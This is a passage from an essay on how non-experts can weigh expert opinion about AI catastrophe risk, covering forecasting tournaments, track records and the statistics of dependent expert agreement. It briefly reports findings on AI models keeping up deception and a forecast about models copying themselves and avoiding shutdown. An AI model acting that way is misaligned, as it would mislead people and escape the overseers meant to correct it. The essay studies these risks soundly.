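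A randomised experiment could separate the two explanations, and Field ran a small one. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions hardly changed. This counts a little against ignorance as the main explanation, but the reading took only five minutes and only 87 people got past that stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

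Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and selection into the field affects how much weight a safety researcher's alarm deserves. Suppose 95% of safety researchers would be alarmed if the danger were real, and 85% would be alarmed even if it weren't, because few unworried people choose the job. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so hearing from one more alarmed safety researcher raises a listener's probability from 10% to 11%. Hearing from a calm one would be much more informative, lowering the probability from 10% to about 4%, because only 5% would be calm if the danger were real, compared with 15% if it weren't.

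### Where experience makes judgement better

A long career doesn't always improve someone's judgement. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Daniel Kahneman had studied the mistakes that confident people make. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that some signs reliably predict what will happen, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions are met, because people can feel just as sure of themselves when neither is.

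The same person can meet these conditions for one task and not for another. Applied to AI, they give roughly the following picture.

| Question | Who has relevant experience | When they find out if they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Will this training run fail? | Engineers | Hours to weeks |
| Can a user get round this model's safeguards? | Security testers | Minutes to days |
| How well will the best model do on a given test next year? | AI researchers and forecasters | A year, though the systems keep changing |
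| How will AI affect employment? | Economists | Years, and the cause may stay in dispute |
| Would people lose control of much more capable systems? | Safety researchers, from experiments on weaker systems | Not until such systems exist |

Intuition deserves less trust for questions in the middle of the table than for those at the top, but people can write down their forecasts and wait to see whether they were right.

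### Forecasts checked against events

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known by mid-2025. These questions covered subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do). Overall, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

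Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The main figures come from a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, and deserve some caution because a language model wrote the summary. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that happened, and domain experts had given 24.6%. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* also reports that an AI won gold in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, an outcome to which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance.

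This makes the domain experts look better on AI, but the comparison only includes outcomes that happened, so someone who gave 90% to every dramatic advance would do very well on it. The AI questions also aren't independent tests. Language models improved quickly at many things at once, so a forecaster who underestimated them on one question probably did so on the rest. The experts may simply have expected faster AI progress than the other forecasters did, at a time when progress was fast.

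Newer forecasts have also become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For one question, panellists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

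METR, which makes these measurements, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. For the median expert forecast to be exactly right, the record could rise by only 18 more minutes in more than seven months.

In the panel's first surveys, in 2025, 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it is saturated when AI systems solve so many of them that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark,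 then declared that tier saturated.

The panel's question was about FrontierMath as a whole, while Epoch's announcement was about 43 problems in a corrected version of one tier. However, the panel's organisers had explained saturation as AI solving, without help, a typical problem that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. An AI that can solve nearly all of Tier 4 very probably meets that description. Most of the experts therefore seem to have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and the forecast still has more than four years to run.

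People can also conclude too early that events have overtaken a forecast. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, that OpenAI had since made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. Nobody should mark the forecast as right or wrong until mathematicians have checked the work.

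Panellists seem to learn from events. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, those who answered both times raised their estimates of how much AI will have affected society by 2040. On a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity, superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters, whose estimates were lower, moved further, which is somewhat reassuring, although nobody will know for years whether either figure is right.

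### From capabilities to catastrophe

Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the domain experts did, and they also thought human extinction less likely. The experts' better record on AI progress does not prove that they are right about extinction.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems able to overpower humanity will exist by 2050, a 5% chance that people would lose control of such systems, and a 40% chance that this would end in catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.4%. If recent progress persuades him to raise the first figure to 80%, his estimate quadruples to 1.6%. Someone who puts the three figures at 80%, 50% and 60% gets 24%, which is still 15 times higher, although the two now agree about capabilities.

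An AI's score in mathematics is almost no direct evidence about the second and third figures. It may be indirectly relevant, since faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe. Someone who has repeatedly been surprised in the same direction by AI progress should also wonder whether the same habits of thought affect the rest of their estimate. A good record of predicting capabilities is therefore a reason to listen to someone about when dangerous systems might arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust them about what would happen next.

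### Auditing one expert

Few experts have answered a fixed set of questions, so checking their records means searching through what they have written. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated human extinction from AI as nearly certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should be wary of deferring too much to Yudkowsky, because his record of predicting technological risks was mixed and he tended to be overconfident.

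Garfinkel began with an essay Yudkowsky wrote in 1999, when he was about 20. It predicted that nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would arrive by 2010 and would probably wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither prediction came true.

Other examples were less clear. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who have a crucial insight and write a modest program that improves itself until it takes over the world. He suggested that economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 billion billion, in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating the importance of computing power and data. In Garfinkel's view, Hanson's position fitted the next decade better, though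 Hanson hadn't foreseen modern AI either.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. This seriously limits what readers can conclude from his list, because they can't calculate a success rate from the misses without knowing how many predictions Yudkowsky made. Someone who got 80 of 100 bold predictions right would still have 20 misses. The list is better evidence for the narrower claim that Yudkowsky has more than once been very confident about a dramatic change that didn't come.

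The replies were long and often critical. One AI safety researcher argued that people who work on new questions end up with mixed records, and that people with cleaner records had mostly made no big claims. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident but also one of the best thinkers on the subject, and he wanted people to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously without adopting his probabilities. He also objected that this kind of audit favours people who have already moved their estimates towards those of their colleagues. Someone who reports an inside view, meaning their own reading of the evidence before that adjustment, will tend to look more extreme.

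Another researcher replied that the probabilities matter a great deal for some decisions. Work to stop an engineered pandemic from causing extinction is only useful if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. At a 50% chance of extinction from AI, such work loses half its value. At 99.99%, a figure that commenters attributed to Yudkowsky, it keeps only 1/10,000 of its value. Others guessed that his considered estimate was nearer 95%, which would leave 1/20. A donor deciding whether to fund such work therefore needs to estimate the probability as well as take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously.

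In a later comment, Garfinkel conceded that he had hardly weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and his part in developing the main arguments. He also regretted not explaining that his examples were the ones that first came to mind after reading many old posts and papers. But he stood by his claim that there was a pattern of overconfidence, and pointed out that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

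Yudkowsky's early prediction of a very sudden AI takeoff needs more careful scoring in 2026 than it did in 2022. Garfinkel counted it against Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022 that many researchers no longer believed in such a takeoff. Four years later, Chan and colleagues took a rapid feedback loop in AI research seriously enough to model it. Their version depends on large companies and enormous computing power, so it doesn't support the idea that a small team in a basement could cause a takeoff.

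A fairer audit would choose in advance which writings to search, collect every prediction clear enough to check, and compare each one with what other people expected at the time. It should treat critics of the AI risk argument the same way, including sceptics who were wrong about what AI would never do. People who say only that nobody can know shouldn't be credited with a good record for saying so.

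### Interests on every side

An expert may also have something to gain from an opinion. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap could exist because companies choose better drugs to study. Even so, a favourable report from a company deserves less weight than one from a nonprofit, and an unfavourable report from a company is particularly informative.

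With AI, it is harder to tell which way incentives bias what experts say. Staff at AI companies often own shares that could lose value if governments stopped development, which gives them a reason to play down the danger. But talk of powerful AI can also attract investors, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large ones. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe may be speaking against his interests or advertising his product. Employees who call for a slowdown take a bigger risk if their employer opposes it. Anthropic and OpenAI did not oppose the July letter.

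Safety organisations rely on donors who think the danger is serious, and an employee who stops believing in it may need a new job. Goldman points out that a whole research community can exaggerate its evidence to attract money, which is especially hard for outsiders to detect because the other experts they might ask share the bias. Field's survey has a mild version of this problem, since a fellowship in AI safety paid for it and supplied most of its safety researchers. This is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the survey, though it doesn't make his percentages wrong.

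Critics have interests too. Some work for companies that want fewer rules. Others study present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, and compete with researchers who study extinction risk for funding and attention. Anyone who has spent years publicly dismissing the danger or warning about it would find it embarrassing to change their mind.

A strong interest makes an expert's opinion weaker evidence, as it did with the mechanic who was short of work, but it doesn't show that the opinion is false. An expert who speaks against their own interest deserves more weight than usual, provided the listener has identified that interest correctly.

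### Whether outsiders can use these tests

Levy agrees that all of Goldman's tests identify real signs of a trustworthy expert, but doubts that novices can apply them well when they need them most. A person needs to know how a field works to judge whether its scientists agree for independent reasons, or whose conflict of interest is worse. Levy thinks that people on every side of a dispute already use these tests, but start from the institutions they happen to trust. The tests therefore mainly help people who already trust the right people to find more of them.

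This fits the AI debate well. Someone who trusts safety researchers will probably read Field's results as a sign that other AI researchers have failed to study AI safety, while someone who distrusts them can conclude that most AI researchers have found nothing in it worth studying.

Levy's objection is weaker for track records, at least when experts have made dated predictions with clear outcomes. Goldman's example is an astronomer who predicts a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone today can check the calculation, but anyone there on the day can see whether the eclipse happens. Levy replies that long-running disputes seldom have such clear outcomes, since the experts also disagree about what counts as success, as they did over lockdowns. Even the math benchmark FrontierMath needed experts to correct it, and Epoch's corrected version, from June 2026, dealt with errors in 42% of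 its problems.

A layperson can check a forecast about AI winning an Olympiad gold medal, much as they can check a prediction of an eclipse. They don't need to understand neural networks to see that 2.3% was a low probability for something that happened three years later. But one such miss proves little, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. A layperson would need many forecasts by the same expert to tell bad luck from bad judgement, and most people whose opinions on AI risk make the news have never published that many.

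## What agreement and disagreement among experts add

When many researchers are alarmed about AI, how strongly their alarm indicates danger depends on how each of them came to be alarmed. People are tempted to count experts because few experts on AI risk have a record that a layperson could check. Even if one researcher's alarm is weak evidence of danger, the alarm of a hundred can seem like strong evidence.

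### When a second opinion adds nothing

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard from the guru learns nothing more by asking a thousand followers. Likewise, if four neighbours uncritically repeat a story they all got from one person, hearing it from all four is no better evidence than hearing it from one.

He proves the point with likelihood ratios. Suppose two experts, A and B, both believe a claim. The probability that both would believe it is the probability that A would, multiplied by the probability that B would given that A does. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is therefore the product of two fractions:

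P(A believes | claim true) / P(A believes | claim false)

×

P(B believes | A believes, claim true) / P(B believes | A believes, claim false)

The upper fraction is the likelihood ratio for A's opinion alone, so anything B adds must come from the lower one. If B is a blind follower, B believes whatever A believes, whether it is true or false. Both probabilities in the lower fraction are then 1, so the fraction is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing.

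This can happen even if B doesn't follow A blindly. He might adopt A's opinion only 80% of the time, but be equally likely to do so whether it is true or false. The lower fraction is then 0.8 divided by 0.8, again 1. Goldman calls such a B a non-discriminating reflector of A. B's agreement is extra evidence only if he is more likely to share A's belief when it is true than when it is false.

In the earlier example, one expert's alarm had a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised a listener's probability of danger from 10% to about 18%. A second, equally good expert then says that he is alarmed too. If he formed his opinion independently, the probability rises to about 31%. If he merely repeats the first expert's opinion, it stays at about 18%. If he would share her alarm 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, his alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the probability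 rises to 25%.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's opinion can carry some weight of its own. The second expert might reach the opinion independently, for instance by running a separate experiment, or might start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and find that they fail. Agreement among experts who learn from each other can therefore still count as evidence, provided that they would have noticed at least some of each other's mistakes. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume this about scientists, because scientists tend to criticise one another. An AI researcher who has tried hard to refute the case for worrying about instrumental convergence, and failed, adds something to that case, while one who picked up the worry from colleagues adds very little, but their signatures on an open letter don't show the difference.

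The philosopher David Coady disputes part of this in *When experts disagree* (2006). He accepts that it is often a bad idea to go by how many experts are on each side, but argues that opinions which aren't independent can sometimes add something. He thinks that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumours are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of counting experts.

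The multiplication in Goldman's proof seems correct, but its premise can easily fail in practice because real followers usually choose whom to follow. If a thousand intelligent people each compared several gurus and picked the same one, their choice is some evidence that he knows his subject, even if they now believe everything he tells them.

Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people who decide one after another sensibly ignore their own evidence. For example, 1,000 experts might each have private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and each announce in turn whichever answer looks more likely. They start out thinking danger and safety equally likely. The first two have alarming evidence and say so. The third has reassuring evidence, but can infer that the first two have alarming evidence, so he says he is alarmed as well. Everyone after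 him is in the same position. All 1,000 experts say they are alarmed, but their statements reflect the private evidence of only two people, so together they justify a probability of danger of about 84%, the same as the first two statements did.

### Agreement that could be predicted

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett instead asks whether someone who knew A's opinion could have predicted B's with certainty before learning it. If so, the two opinions together count as one, regardless of who influenced whom.

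His main example is a logic exam. You can't do one of the problems, so you peek at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have the other, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Since you could have predicted his answer from hers, it gives you no extra reason to side with Beth over Anna.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected that copying needn't be mindless. If Chad made sure that Beth was good at logic before he copied her, then his agreement seems to support her answer. Barnett replies that Chad's agreement adds support only if you didn't already know how his check had turned out. In that case, you learn from it that he found Beth reliable. If you already knew that he trusted her, you could have predicted his answer, so seeing it adds nothing.

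The test also applies to people who have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, and a woman called Dawn judges it by how they move their heads. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, there is a 50% chance that it is male, because the millions all use the same method and were certain to give the same answer. Similarly, ten forecasters who extend the same graph of AI progress will arrive at much the same date even if they have never spoken, and a flaw in the graph would mislead all ten.

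The less experts copy one another, the more their agreement adds. If Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six, Beth's answer alone justifies about 83% confidence. If Chad always copies her, his agreement adds nothing. If they work independently, the chance that both are right is 25/36 and the chance that both are wrong is 1/36, so their agreement justifies a confidence of 25/26, or about 96%. If Chad sometimes copies Beth, the right figure is between 83% and 96%.

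Agreement can be worth even more than this when two people tend to make different mistakes. Barnett imagines reliable students who look for chances to disagree with each other, or whose strengths lie in different topics. If they never make the same mistake, any answer they agree on must be right.

By this standard, Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's signatures on another warning about AI would add little to the evidence from their earlier ones, since anyone could have predicted them. Yann LeCun's signature would surprise almost everyone and would deserve far more attention. When an argument has persuaded someone, Barnett suggests asking how likely that person would have been to accept it if it were bad. A researcher whose friends, employer and funders all accept an argument may have been likely to accept it whether or not it was good.

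### What a long list of names is worth

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much dependence between experts' errors reduces the value of consulting a group. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate some quantity, that their errors are typically the same size, and that *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. An *r* of 0 means that one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and an *r* of 1 means that they all make the same error.

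Averaging the estimates cancels out errors that are peculiar to individuals, but not errors that everyone shares. If a single expert's error has variance σ² (the average of its square, when errors are centred on zero), the average of the *n* estimates has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

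effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 100 experts with a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, so they are equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts. Adding more experts barely raises the effective number, because it can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
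| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Real experts don't fit the assumptions exactly, because some are more accurate than others and colleagues probably share more errors than strangers do. The formula is also only a rough guide to signatures, since it concerns averages of numerical estimates. Still, it shows why the length of a list can mislead. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,134 people who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by 28 July 2026 would be worth about 3.3 independent experts, hardly more than the first hundred alone.

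Making a list of experts more varied helps much more than making it longer. Suppose a list has ten experts from each of two fields, with a correlation of 0.3 within each field and none between the fields. Each group of ten is worth 2.7 independent experts, so the twenty are worth 5.4, which is more than any number of experts from one field would be worth. An organiser who wants a list to persuade people would do better to add a few signatories who have looked at different evidence than another thousand from the same companies.

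Nobody knows what *r* is for opinions about AI catastrophe. We can't infer it from how often experts agree, because good experts often agree without sharing any errors. Barnett's two students would give the same answer at least two thirds of the time just because each is usually right. To measure *r*, we would need many questions that the same experts had answered and whose correct answers were later found. No such record exists for catastrophes. Forecasts of AI capabilities are a partial substitute, and the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament show that most people erred in the same direction on those. This is a reason to doubt that *r* is close to zero, but it doesn't give a figure for catastrophes.

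The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field often take their views from the same person, even if they never influence each other directly.

If signatories published their reasons, readers could see how many rely on the same estimates and how many on their own experiments, which a list of names doesn't show. If *r*, the average correlation between signatories' opinions, is 0.05, a hundred names count as about 17 independent opinions. If it is 0.8, they count as about 1.2.

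### When experts are split

Goldman accepts that a novice may reasonably side with the majority when nearly all the experts agree and are somewhat independent of one another. He is much more sceptical of doing so when opinion is divided, because a smaller group that is more reliable or more independent can outweigh a larger one. For example, if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he wouldn't advise a novice to believe the creationists.

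Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, argues that a majority can fail to settle a question even if all the experts are equally competent, judge independently and rely on the same good source of evidence. He thinks an expert's yes is often more or less trustworthy than the same expert's no, but people who simply count votes treat the two as equally trustworthy.

The earlier example of safety researchers, most of whom would be alarmed whether or not the danger was real, shows how the majority view can mislead. Alarm from one of these researchers has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, while calm has a ratio of one third. If two are alarmed and one is calm, a listener who began with a 10% probability that the danger is real should lower it to about 4%. It would take ten alarmed researchers to outweigh the calm one, even if their judgments were independent. In a field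 whose members are seldom alarmed, a few alarmed people could outweigh a large calm majority for the same reason.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament partly to see whether discussion would bring participants' forecasts closer together. Between June and October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages, refining their own forecasts and then collaborating in teams. The organisers offered prizes for good rationales. Nobody can yet check a prediction about 2100, so for distant questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

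Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that AI experts and superforecasters discussed AI risk without persuading each other much, although their forecasts of near-term AI progress were often similar. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Despite their lower estimates, superforecasters gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing threats to humanity.

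Critics had several explanations. One participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another, Damien Laird, thought that people participated less as the months went by. The writer Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months wasn't long enough to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. The organisers' description of the experts supports part of the complaint, since the group included graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks alongside well-published AI researchers.

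Other critics worried that the tournament's background material had anchored the forecasts, meaning that people stayed too close to the numbers they were shown. The material on AI listed seven earlier estimates or ranges. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and "0 to 10%". The experts' median of 3% for extinction was suspiciously close to the most common figure. Anchoring may also have lowered some estimates. One participant, who put the chance of extinction at 22%, thought that others had treated an earlier estimate of 10% as the extreme position and hadn't wanted to go beyond it.

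There is good evidence that wording and examples can greatly change such estimates. When the organisers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% with one version of the questions and 1 in 15 million with another. One version used percentages and the other used odds, and the two gave different example probabilities. Experts may be harder to sway, but a shift by a factor of 750,000 is a good reason not to treat small probability estimates as measurements.

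Anchoring doesn't easily explain why the groups disagreed, since both could read the same list. It would have had to affect the experts more, which is possible but unproven. But anchoring does make agreement within each group weaker evidence. If thirty people all start from 5% and adjust a little, their answers will be close together whether or not 5% was a good place to start. Socializing with the same people can have a similar effect. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

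### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues dealt with several of these complaints in a follow-up study in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other well-informed people whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the concerned participants. Because the organisers picked people for their opposing views, the gap between the groups can't be used to estimate how common either view is among experts.

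The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read introductions to the case for worrying about AI and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Both groups were forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that left either fewer than a million people or an economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

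Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to governments and the public beginning to respond to AI, rather than to anything a sceptic had told them. Each group could describe the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

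The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question. They and the organisers proposed about 250, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

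Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a pair whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found these abilities, the concerned participant's estimate would rise from 22.9% to 30.5% and the sceptic's would stay close to 0.2%, which would widen the gap. If METR didn't find them, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought METR was more likely not to find them, so the crux was expected to narrow the gap mostly by lowering the concerned participant's estimate.

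The effect is so small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently believe they have more than a one in ten chance of later putting it above 1%, because that chance alone would make their present estimate higher than 0.1%. Participants also considered only one crux at a time. Several surprises together might change people's minds by more than the sum of their separate effects, but the study didn't cover that.

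Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic's would not change. One of the five, Paul Christiano, has since become more alarmed. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if the median superforecaster came to put the chance of AI extinction at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably expected their peers to change their minds only for good reasons. Even so, each person's estimate depends partly on their peers' estimates, which makes a group's agreement weaker evidence.

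The concerned participants also put more trust in long theoretical arguments about systems that don't exist yet, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One sceptic complained of "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence", and several pointed out that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. A concerned participant answered that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. Both sides are correct that a conclusion becomes less probable with every separate condition it needs, so they were disagreeing about which outcome needs more conditions.

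This difference showed in their forecasts. If most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem agreed on a theoretical solution by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2%, while the median sceptic would keep theirs at 0.10%. These forecasts reflected different views of how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that it usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

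On some questions the groups were surprisingly close. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. They put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within a thousand years at 40% and 30%, though the concerned group expected such an outcome much sooner. Agreement between people chosen because they disagree is stronger evidence than the same agreement within one group, as it was with Barnett's two argumentative students. But they were all following the same news in the spring when GPT-4 had just appeared, so they could still share some errors.

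### What lasting disagreement does to the numbers

After eight weeks of discussion, the participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues had heard each other's arguments and could repeat them, yet one group's median was still more than 160 times the other's. It is much less plausible at that point than at the start of a disagreement that one side has evidence the other lacks. Most of the remaining gap must come from how the participants weighed the arguments, or from assumptions they couldn't easily put into words.

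This limits what an outsider can learn from either number. Suppose 50% of careful forecasters would join the concerned group if the danger were real, and 40% would if it were not, because they tend to trust long arguments. The likelihood ratio for a concerned forecaster's opinion is then only 1.25. A listener who starts at 10% should move to about 12% after hearing from a concerned forecaster, or to about 8% after hearing from a sceptic. These percentages are invented, and a listener with reason to think that careful people usually find the truth should use a higher ratio. But the two groups' failure to converge is evidence that careful people often don't find it on this question, since at least one group must be badly wrong.

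One objection is that this gives disagreement too much weight, since one group may have read the evidence correctly and the other may not have. Philosophers who hold what Barnett calls steadfast views think that someone who has responded correctly to shared evidence needn't change their mind when an equally reliable person disagrees. The truth also needn't lie between two opinions. A careful biologist who fails to persuade a creationist over eight weeks shouldn't move halfway towards creationism, and neither should a bystander who can see how each of them reasons.

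The objection is sound, and either the sceptics or the concerned group may be right, but an outsider who knows only "20%" and "0.12%" can't tell which. He would need to look at their reasons, which is easier with this study than with most because it published the participants' arguments along with their numbers. A reader who thinks that an AI could never kill people in remote places has grounds to side with the sceptics on extinction. But the disagreement remained large when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity. The concerned group's median was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

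An outsider could also investigate the assumption that divides the groups. One concerned participant, summarising the sceptics' case, wrote that arguments with many steps and vague concepts have often been wrong. Historians could test this by collecting similar past arguments about new technologies, including those that predicted safety, and counting how many were right. The result would help an outsider decide how much to trust people who reason this way, though it wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

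## What a stated probability tells the reader, and what it leaves out

If an official asks two experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, one might answer 15% and the other 20%. The right figure for her could be well below 15% or well above 20%, depending on what the experts mean and what they know, although she might reasonably average their answers to get 17.5%. Some critics think she should use neither answer.

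### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would accept it without asking for evidence. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory, or from a record of good judgement. Forecasts of human extinction from AI, they argue, fail on all three. They don't object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions, but they think a government owes people a better explanation when it restricts what they do.

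Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. The choice of class might change the estimate by around 20%, which is a small enough difference for an insurer to accept. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

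In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replies that many serious risks have no clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but governments still have to consider how likely another nuclear war is. She cites a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. In December 2021, four days after the question opened, forecasters put the chance at 34%. Their forecast reached 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article saying that Russia would not invade, and the invasion began on 24 February. This is some evidence that forecasters can be useful when people disagree about the right comparison. It applies less clearly to AI, because countries have often invaded their neighbours but no species has ever built a machine more intelligent than itself.

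A better reply splits the question into steps, because some of the steps have data. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time. Experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people in earnest, or how society would respond. The first premise therefore holds for the whole question but not for every part.

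The premise about theory is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, although no large one has hit the earth in recorded history. Scientists can work out how often large impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model of one step, such as the analysis of automated research by Chan and colleagues, which does not extend to loss of control.

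### Records and rare events

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They doubt that even an excellent forecasting record makes these estimates trustworthy, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and a record on ordinary events gives almost no information about skill at predicting rare ones.

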